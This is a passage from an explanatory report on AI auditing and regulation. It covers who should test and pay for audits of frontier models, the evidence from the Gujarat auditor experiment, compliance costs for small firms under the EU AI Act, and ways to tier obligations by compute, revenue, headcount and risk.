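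Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially tests of a model's internals. Under public supervision, private auditors could review management and security, and test models through their ordinary interface. For Orrery, a state institute might test whether the unfiltered model could help design a biological weapon, while an accounting firm checked whether managers followed the company's release policy. That way, the government would not have to share classified weapons knowledge with a private tester.

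The nine cases show who does the checking in each industry, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it works. Even in aviation, the US regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. Making a public body responsible for audits doesn't help much if it lacks the staff to do them.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of people for AI audits. At the start of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart had far less. Governments also have conflicts of interest. A ministry that wants Orrery for its army, or wants a national company to win a race, may not welcome a finding that delays the model. Political pressure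 would be easier to notice if governments published the results where security allows and let private auditors examine the same model.

### Insurers who demand audits

An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has a good reason to want an honest audit. In the 1860s, when boiler explosions were common, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover Sieve, or charge more, until an auditor had tested it.

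Brundage and colleagues think it would be better if insurers or regulators paid auditors, rather than the companies under audit. Two of the co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells audits and insurance together. They accept, however, that insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI much better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

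For example, suppose an insurer covers Sieve's maker for up to $5 million, and there is a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. These figures are invented, but they give an expected loss of $100,000 a year. An audit that halved the chance of a claim would reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a year, so the insurer would be willing to pay $20,000 for one.

Now suppose an insurer covers Orrery's developer for up to $500 million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, the public's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the insurer's is only $500,000 because its payout is capped. If a $1 million AAL-2 audit halved the risk, it would save the public $50 million a year but the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

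Insurers also need to know whether their policies cover harm from AI. Many general policies were written before insurers considered this harm, and some insurers now want to exclude it, often seeking a regulator's approval to do so. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide these requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Clear exclusions would show businesses which risks they were bearing themselves and give them a reason to prefer models that had passed an audit. A developer that sells nothing to businesses or governments would feel little of this pressure.

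### Who should pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to the auditee-pays model by the end of 2026, but the Illinois and California laws passed that year both still allow it. Changing who pays does not necessarily change who chooses, and the choice may matter more. The main arrangements leave different problems:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What can still go wrong |
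|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The developer | The developer | The auditor fears losing the client |
| Fixed fee | The developer | The developer, at a set price | Auditors compete by being lenient, as New York's garages did |
| Rotation | The developer, with a change every few years | The developer | The auditor wants a good reputation with its next client |
| Pooled fund only | The developer | All developers, through a levy | An unhappy developer can still choose somebody else |
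| Pooled fund with assignment | A public or independent body | All developers, through a levy | The auditor keeps its fee even if it does little work |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer ignores losses above the policy limit |

Rotation gives a new auditor the chance to find what the last one missed, but it loses the last one's knowledge of the company. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked more hours than usual in their first year, but the quality of reported earnings was still lower for the first three years after a change. Orrery may be harder to learn than a set of accounts, and a developer might release a dozen models before a new auditor fully understood the company. Rotating the lead auditor while keeping some of the technical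 team might lose less knowledge.

#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many plants there with a high potential to pollute must get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, which sent its report to the state's pollution regulator.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

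- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over its income.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's pollution measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They said that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

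Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audited plants under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new one but kept giving false readings under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

At the end of the experiment, technicians measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was also lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The effect is modest, but very few studies of auditing show any effect on the harm audits are supposed to prevent.

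The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some indication of its separate effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat checks were real. The changes may also depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no need to please the plant could invent the readings without visiting, unless somebody might repeat them. Repeat checks alone might not be enough if a plant could still dismiss an honest auditor.

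The evidence from Gujarat therefore doesn't prove that pooled payment works on its own, and anyone who copies only the cheapest part of the approach can't count on the same result.

#### Applying it to AI

Checking an audit of Sieve is quite similar to checking an audit of a factory chimney, because an independent technician can repeat the paired-CV test and compare the result with the auditor's. Orrery's audits are harder to check. An inspector can repeat a test of whether the model writes attack code, but no instrument measures whether Orrery's managers would hide a serious incident. A bonus for matching the repeat check could also discourage frontier auditors from running unusual tests, which sometimes find the most important problems. The inspector should check that these auditors' evidence supports their conclusions, without rewarding them for agreeing with the inspector.

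The pooled fund would be affordable for frontier developers. Ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, and $1 million for repeat checks, would cost $11 million a year. Even if each of the ten developers had only $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the Illinois audit, this would be 0.22% of their combined revenue. A levy in proportion to revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies.

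Assigning auditors to developers would be more controversial. Orrery's developer could reasonably object to giving its secrets to an auditor with weak security or close ties to a rival. Stein and colleagues propose appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The appointing body could draw at random from those qualified and let the developer reject a name only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. With about ten suppliers, some draws would have only two or three candidates, but the developer still couldn't choose the most agreeable one.

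Frontier developers are too few for an experiment to separate the effects of these reforms. New York City could run one with its hiring audits, because many companies need them and the auditors all use the same formula. The city could assign auditors at random to some employers, repeat the auditors' calculations for others, do both for a third group, and leave the rest under the present rules. It would first need a reliable list of the employers that must be audited.

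## Do compliance costs fall hardest on small firms?

Most compliance costs don't rise in proportion to revenue. Writing a procedure for handling complaints about Sieve takes about as long whether ten employers use the tool or a thousand, so a company with few customers spends a larger share of its revenue on it. A levy proportional to revenue, like the one suggested above for frontier audits, instead takes the same share from every company.

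Suppose compliance costs a company a fixed amount *F*, plus *v* for each employee. Then

*share of revenue* = (*F* + *v* × staff) ÷ revenue

If all companies earn the same revenue per employee, compliance costs that rise in proportion to staff take up the same share of revenue at each one, but fixed costs take up ten times as large a share at a company one-tenth the size.

### Three companies with one high-risk product

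The most detailed estimates of AI Act compliance costs come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission funded while drafting the law. They cover what a company would pay to set up a quality management system, get a notified body to check it, and bring one high-risk product to market.

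Most of the numbers came from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a medical device maker with 100 employees. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey thought his estimates were the most realistic. For smaller companies, the researchers assumed that half of most set-up, audit and document costs were fixed and the other half grew with the number of staff. They treated the yearly costs of staying compliant as entirely fixed.

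The table applies their formula to three companies that had no quality system before the law. The revenue figures assume €150,000 per employee.

| | 10 staff | 40 staff | 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €1.5 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Cost in the first year | €177,000–252,000 | €206,000–302,000 | €264,000–401,000 |
| Share of revenue | 12–17% | 3.4–5.0% | 1.8–2.7% |
| Cost in each later year | €71,400 | €71,400 | €71,400 |
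| Share of revenue | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

In the first year, the ten-person company pays about two-thirds as much as the 100-person company but has only a tenth of the revenue. The largest fixed cost is €62,400 a year for a full-time employee to keep the quality system up to date, who would make up a tenth of the ten-person company's staff. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes labour costs €32 an hour, and most experts at the workshop said AI specialists cost more.

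The estimates leave out legal fees, which vary widely, and the sales a company loses while it waits for approval. They also leave out the cost of meeting the Act's technical requirements, such as good training data and human oversight. Renda and colleagues estimate this cost at about €29,000 for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost, without subtracting the cost of work that careful developers do anyway.

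The large difference between the three companies comes partly from assuming that half the set-up cost is fixed, a figure nobody had measured. The researchers also expected competition to lower prices and make the gap between small and large companies very small in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the share that yearly upkeep takes from the ten-person company is ten times the share it takes from the 100-person one.

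### The argument over €400,000

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew much more alarming conclusions from the same research. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. In a press release, Mueller added that a typical small or medium-sized business using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original research, disputed both figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

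CEPS was right that Mueller's €31 billion estimate was too high. Mueller had apparently applied the 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues assumed that these systems made up 10% of the total, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The full 17% also applies only to a company that isn't already doing any of the required work. The original research estimated the total European cost for 2021 to 2025 at about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

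Mueller's €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. CEPS suggested that Mueller had added the highest cost of a new quality system, €330,000, to the yearly upkeep of €71,400. But Renda and colleagues give almost the same total, €401,450, as the upper estimate for a company with 100 employees. Mueller's mistake was to apply it to businesses with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, as Tech Monitor reported. For a company with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

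Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the figure to calculate that profits would fall by 40% at a company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. With the correct upper estimate for 50 employees, profits would fall by 32% in the first year and about 7% in later years. Voss called this company an average European SME, but the great majority of SMEs are much smaller.

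The two sides also disagreed about which companies already had a quality system. Mueller counted the cost of setting one up. Commission staff replied that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Medical device makers may already have one, since their customers and regulators expect it, but Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to. EU legislators later called the quality system "one of the most costly obligations" in a passage of the Act reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 146*.

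The same formula gives very different results for Sieve's maker, depending on these assumptions:

| Assumptions for a company with 40 staff | First-year cost | Share of €6 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New quality system, checked by a notified body | €206,000–302,000 | 3.4–5.0% |
| New quality system, self-assessment | €149,000–219,000 | 2.5–3.7% |
| Existing quality system with its own staff, self-assessment | €34,000–48,000 | 0.6–0.8% |

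If Sieve's maker has no quality system yet, the second row fits it best, because the Act lets makers of hiring tools assess themselves. The third row leaves out the employee's €62,400 salary. Renda and colleagues included it in their totals for companies with an existing quality system, although they also wrote that such companies would do the work anyway.

Outside checks make up just over a quarter of the cost in the first row. Cheaper auditors would therefore help a small company less than ready-made procedures, templates and software that reduced its own staff's work.

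Estimates of compliance costs can depend heavily on the method used. In *The AI Act*, the consultants Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) imagined an AI company with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. When they listed the software and staff time it would need, the cost came to €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue. When they treated compliance as a fixed percentage of the company's AI business, the cost came to almost €4 million and compliance would have required 70 of the 150 employees. The first method is much more believable and fits the 2021 estimates fairly well, although the consultants hoped that others would test it on real companies.

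National totals don't show whether compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 research by Renda and colleagues for adding up compliance costs without examining how unevenly they might fall or how much companies would pass on to consumers. This is a little harsh, since Renda and colleagues did discuss small firms, but they had no data on what any company had paid under the Act.

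### What the omnibus was supposed to save

In November 2025, the European Commission estimated that its proposed amendments to the AI Act, part of the digital omnibus, would save €297 million to €433 million a year (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025).

Very little of this saving relates to the costs in the tables above. About €223 million would come from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that this duty cost €1,000 for each of about 223,000 companies that used AI and had at least ten employees. Another €68 million to €204 million would come from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready. Simpler documents for small mid-caps would save only €2.5 million, or €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies.

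The amendments also let all SMEs use a simplified quality system, which only micro enterprises could do before. The European Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but did not estimate how much they would save. This change matters most to Sieve's maker, which would save €14,000 to €28,000 if the change cut the cost of setting up its quality system by a quarter.

Eunews (2025) reported that relief for small and mid-sized companies, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. That figure appears to combine savings on staff training and documentation. If so, only about 1% of it comes from documentation. The training savings would also go to large companies, and the calculation leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees.

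Even the saving on training is now doubtful, because the final law, in force since 27 July 2026, softened the training duty but did not remove it. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm adds that the later deadlines for high-risk systems do not materially reduce the work. The delay does help small companies spread the cost over more years, and without it, late standards would have made compliance more expensive.

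The European Commission also advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 in its *Digital Package*, but that figure covers data and cybersecurity rules too. Some start-ups had asked for relief from overlap between laws. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) complained of duplicate documents and assessments, and of enforcement that differs between member states.

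### What happened under older laws

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on small firms. Older laws give some idea of what to expect.

#### Audits of financial controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the managers of listed American companies to assess their companies' controls over financial reporting. An outside auditor then had to give an opinion on those controls. The SEC gave companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million more time to comply.

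*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this limit as a natural experiment, comparing companies slightly above it, which had to comply in 2004, with similar companies slightly below it, which did not. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended. On balance, it lowered the market value of small companies, which suggests that investors thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

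This is unusually good evidence because it compares similar companies under different rules. Some companies kept their share value below the limit to avoid the law, which complicates the comparison. The companies were also much larger than Sieve's maker, and the audit fees did not include the time their staff spent preparing.

Small companies already paid more for ordinary audits relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 at companies worth more than $1 billion. Most of these small companies had not yet had to comply with section 404, so the gap came mainly from the fixed costs of an audit, as in the AI Act estimates.

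#### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to nearly every company that handles personal data. Renda and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that compliance cost €330 to €495 per employee, or €33,000 to €49,500 for a company with 100 employees. That is about an eighth of their estimate for the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover far fewer companies but will probably burden each one much more.

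*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. The paper estimates that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Since the law affected the whole store at once, there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Some of the apps that disappeared may have had few users or poor privacy, and the law was partly meant to remove apps with poor privacy.

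Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the US and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. An early version of the study found that, relative to the US, the number of EU deals fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. The study covers only the first months, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law, so some investors may have been waiting to find out.

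The effect on suppliers is better documented. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements or counting visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher in advertising, which regulators were examining most closely.

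*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared small and large companies using data from 61 countries. Profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the GDPR, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The exact figures deserve caution because exposed companies differ from others in many ways, but a large fixed cost of compliance would produce this pattern.

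None of these four studies puts a value on the privacy people gained, so they can show that small firms paid more but not that the law was a mistake.

#### A burden that peaks in the middle

American data suggest that the smallest companies do not always carry the heaviest burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used records of the jobs at each workplace, and the tasks those jobs involve, to estimate how much workplaces spent from 2002 to 2014 on employees who dealt with regulations. On average, compliance took 1.34% of a company's wage bill. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then fell.

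This pattern makes sense if a growing company loses exemptions and attracts more attention from regulators, which raises its costs, but can also spread fixed costs over more sales. The first effect is stronger until the company reaches about 500 employees, when the second overtakes it.

The wage measure probably understates the burden on very small companies. A bank employs its own compliance staff, whereas a company of ten people may pay an outside lawyer, or the founder may do the work. Neither shows up as a compliance job. The study also covers regulation in general, much of which exempts small companies, so its results don't show what happens under a law that applies the same rules to companies of every size.

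For the AI Act, the result is a reason to pay attention to companies just above the SME limit. A company with 500 employees falls in the EU's new small mid-cap class. EU legislators justified that class in the amending law (available on EUR-Lex) by arguing that growing companies face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs.

### Duties that customers pass on

American frontier laws put almost no direct audit burden on small firms. The Illinois audit covers only a few very large developers. Even at the law's revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost a developer 0.2% of its annual revenue, a much smaller share than the lowest estimate for Sieve's maker under the AI Act. Anyone who argues that the Illinois audit will seriously harm start-ups has to explain how the cost would reach them.

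An audit requirement could reach small firms through their customers. A large company that has to show its own systems are safe will want evidence about what it buys, so it sends its suppliers questionnaires, adds clauses to their contracts or asks for a certificate. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had this effect on payroll firms. Auditors of listed companies needed to know whether the outside firms that ran those companies' payrolls had good controls, so many payroll firms, including private ones that the law did not cover, paid for audit reports of their own.

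The AI Act writes some of this pressure into law. Suppose Sieve's maker buys its CV-reading software from a company with four employees. Even if that company doesn't make a high-risk system itself, the Act requires it to agree in writing with Sieve's maker on what information and technical help it will provide. Most free, open-source components are exempt.

A small company that only uses AI has a lighter burden than one that develops it. Renda and colleagues distinguish small developers, who must pay for assessments, from small businesses that buy a finished and certified product. A shop that uses Sieve doesn't pay directly for Sieve's assessment, although the price probably includes some of the cost.

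Questionnaires can become expensive because each customer writes its own. Suppose 30 large customers each send Sieve's maker a questionnaire every year that takes 12 hours to answer. At €60 an hour, that would cost €21,600 a year, or 0.4% of its revenue. A ten-person rival that wanted to sell to the same 30 customers would spend the same amount, which would be 1.4% of its revenue.

Legislators can exempt small firms from a law, but a supermarket chain has no reason to exempt them from its purchasing rules. A chain worried about being sued over a biased hiring tool may demand more from an unknown supplier than from a famous one. The websites in the GDPR study dropped many of their small suppliers altogether.

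The EU's sustainability reporting rules created a similar problem. They applied to large companies, which asked their small suppliers for data in many different formats. In July 2025 the Commission recommended a voluntary standard so that small companies could prepare one set of answers for everyone. A standard questionnaire for AI suppliers would help in the same way if large customers agreed to accept it, and it would cost governments very little.

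Not all of this pressure comes from AI laws. The supermarket chain would want to know whether Sieve works even if no law required it to ask, and a good questionnaire may reveal a real problem. Counting every hour spent reassuring customers as a cost of regulation would therefore overstate that cost.

### Can an audit help an unknown company?

Supporters of AI audits argue that small firms can gain from them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Compliance Playbook for SMEs under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a programme for a trade association's event, presents compliance as a "trust advantage" with customers. This is a sales pitch, but there is a good argument for it. Customers know almost nothing about Sieve's maker, so they would learn more from a credible audit of it than from an audit of a famous software company, which they can already judge partly by its years in business and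 its other products.

*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) examines a badge that eBay gives its best-rated sellers in Britain, comparing nearly identical listings from sellers with and without it. The badge increased demand most for sellers with a short record. It also had a larger effect where few other sellers had one and where competition was strong. A start-up selling hiring software fits this description well, at least while few of its rivals have been audited.

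After the UK stopped requiring many small private companies to have their accounts audited, some continued voluntarily. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) found that these companies' credit ratings improved, even though they had been audited both before and after the change. Choosing to be audited showed lenders that they had little to hide. Companies that gave up their audits received lower ratings.

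A compulsory audit cannot set a company apart, because every company has one. It can still reassure customers by catching errors, and it may persuade them to trust the whole industry. But a start-up that wants to stand out gains more from a voluntary audit, or from one stricter than the law requires.

These examples may make AI audits look better than they are. eBay's badge reflects a seller's actual sales and doesn't require a start-up to hire anyone. Credit agencies know how to read audited accounts, but many purchasing departments could not tell a strict AI audit from a weak one. If a careless rival can buy an equally impressive certificate for less, paying for a strict audit won't help an honest company stand out.

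The benefit also shrinks as certificates become common. When most suppliers have one, a customer may reject any company that doesn't, as many already do with SOC 2 reports. A start-up then has to buy the certificate just to be considered, which makes it another fixed cost.

Whether a voluntary audit is worth buying depends on its price and how many contracts it might help to win. Suppose an audit of Sieve costs €40,000, each new contract brings in €50,000 of profit, and the company bids for ten contracts a year. The audit then pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of winning each contract by eight percentage points. A newer company might bid for only two, and the same audit would have to raise its chances by 40 points.

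## How can obligations be tiered by size and risk?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a law that treats every company alike costs Sieve's maker a larger share of its revenue than it costs Orrery's developer. Legislators can correct this with tiered obligations, which grow with the size of the firm or the danger of what it makes. Size and danger don't always match. A ten-person company can release a model that helps people build weapons, and a bank with 50,000 staff may use AI only to sort its post. It is fairest to base the decision to check a product on its danger, and to base the firm's paperwork and share of the bill on its size.

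### Four yardsticks

| Yardstick | What it measures | Where laws use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | 10²⁶ operations in California, New York and Illinois; 10²⁵ in the EU | Misses dangerous models that are cheap to train |
| Revenue | Roughly, what a firm can afford | $500 million in the same three states | Misses rich laboratories that sell little |
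| Headcount | Size of the organisation | EU size classes, with financial limits; Colorado's 2024 law | A small team can affect millions of people |
| Risk of the use | Harm if the product fails at a particular job | The EU's high-risk list; Colorado's laws | Fits models with many possible uses badly |

#### Training compute

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law share so many definitions that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. All three set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10²⁵, but a developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

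A common approximation for language models is

*operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

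A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and a small firm is unlikely to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations by accident. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it, which would cost about $139 million at an illustrative $2 an hour.

Compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do. V3 competed with the leading models of its day on many tests, although its training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American threshold.

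Brundage and colleagues add that early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers now gain more from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The Illinois threshold counts computing power used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but not computing power used after training, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Any fixed number will need revision. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

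#### Revenue

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a company with $500 million in sales can afford a $1 million audit. The three state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and owe Illinois no audit. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but the final law uses revenue instead. Computing spending is harder to verify from public accounts, but it measures the activity that creates the risk.

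The revenue test also lags, because it is based on the previous calendar year. If a developer earned $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, Illinois would not treat it as large until January 2029, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later. By then the developer might have been selling a frontier model for more than a year.

#### Headcount

Colorado's 2024 AI law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management programme and the yearly impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and used it as its developer intended. These deployers still had to tell people about the system and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

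That law never took effect. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a law that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and has no exemption for small deployers (Alston & Bird, 2026). LawFuel reported an exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff, but the signed text of *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) does not include one. An earlier Colorado bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue.

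The new law isn't necessarily harsher on small firms, because it drops the risk programmes and impact assessments for everyone. A shop that rejects an applicant with Sieve's help must explain the tool's role within 30 days and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase lets the duty vary with a firm's means without a fixed cutoff. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing, which helps firms without a legal department.

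Colorado's change is sound because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the employer has 40 staff or 4,000. Headcount is an especially weak measure for AI companies, which can serve many more customers without hiring many more people. Sieve's maker has 40 employees and may affect more job seekers than a recruitment agency with 1,000. A headcount limit also encourages firms to use contractors or software instead of employees.

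#### Risk of the use

The EU's high-risk list is based on what a product is used for. Sieve counts as high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job, while the same software used to sort recipes would not. This concentrates the obligations on uses that could harm people.

Orrery can write a poem or help plan a cyberattack, so the list works less well for it, and the EU sorts general-purpose models by compute instead. Makers are also the first to assess their own products. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. Its maker must document this reasoning and register the system. Sieve could not use this exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act.

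### What the EU gives small firms

The EU tiers obligations by the risk of the use and eases them for smaller companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, extended part of that relief to small mid-caps, the companies just above the SME limit.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents | A simplified form, which notified bodies must accept | The same |
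| Quality management system | Some parts simplified, if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises | Proportionate to size, but no simplified version |
| Fees for outside conformity assessment | Reduced according to size and market | No reduction required |
| Maximum fine for most violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower | The same |
| Maximum fine for prohibited practices | €35 million or 7%, whichever is lower | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |
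| National regulatory sandboxes | Priority access, normally free | No right to priority |
| EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | Priority access | Priority access |

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

With €6 million in turnover, Sieve's maker could face a fine of up to €180,000 for most violations, instead of €15 million. The lower cap is still a real penalty, since at a 10% margin the fine could take 30% of a year's profit. The reduced assessment fees don't help the company, because makers of hiring tools assess themselves. Where an outside assessment is compulsory, the Act does not compensate notified bodies for the reduced fees, so one with a long waiting list would have a reason to serve its larger clients first.

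The condition on the simplified quality system could exclude some start-ups. A company usually counts as a partner enterprise if it owns at least 25% of another, although the EU makes exceptions for venture capital funds and some other investors. If a large software company bought 30% of Sieve's maker, the start-up could lose access to the simplified system without hiring anybody.

None of these concessions lowers the standard the product must meet. Sieve needs the same human oversight and data quality as a rival product from a company with 10,000 employees. ACT, the trade group, had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. It thinks the omnibus resolves several of its members' concerns but leaves gaps. Cutting paperwork while keeping the standard is the right choice for hiring tools, although it limits how much a small firm can save.

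### Cliffs and slopes

A threshold creates a cliff when a little growth triggers a large cost. Suppose a law costs every company with 50 or more staff €200,000 a year, and each employee brings in €15,000 of profit. Hiring a 50th person would then earn a company €15,000 but cost it €200,000.

A sliding scale could charge a company €4,000 for each employee above 50, up to the full €200,000 at 100 employees.

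| Staff | Profit before the law | Profit with a cliff at 50 | Profit with a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | €735,000 | €735,000 | €735,000 |
| 50 | €750,000 | €550,000 | €750,000 |
| 63 | €945,000 | €745,000 | €893,000 |
| 100 | €1,500,000 | €1,300,000 | €1,300,000 |

With the cliff, the company earns less with 50 to 62 staff than with 49, so an owner who cannot quickly grow to 63 is better off staying at 49. With the sliding scale, each new employee adds €11,000 to earnings after compliance costs.

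The slope must be long enough to have this effect. If *F* is the full cost of the law and *p* is the profit from each employee, the number of extra employees over which the cost rises must satisfy

*length of the slope* > *F* ÷ *p*

In the example, *F* ÷ *p* is 13.3, so a slope of 50 employees is more than enough, while a slope of ten would still make growth unprofitable.

Payments are easy to tier, but many duties are not. For example, a company either has an independent audit or it doesn't. One solution is to give every firm above 50 staff the same audit and vary how much of the fee each firm pays. A company with 60 staff would pay 20%, and a public fund or an industry levy would pay the rest. Another is to vary the audit's depth, from a document review every three years for the smallest firms to yearly tests for the largest. Lighter audits provide less protection, so this option makes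 sense only where the product is less risky.

The small mid-cap class replaces one large step with two smaller ones. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* describes the class's aim as avoiding "cliff-edge situations" when a company outgrows SME status. The second step can still be large, though. A small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million for most violations. If it outgrows the class, the maximum rises to €15 million, even if its sales have barely changed.

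### Do firms stay small to avoid the rules?

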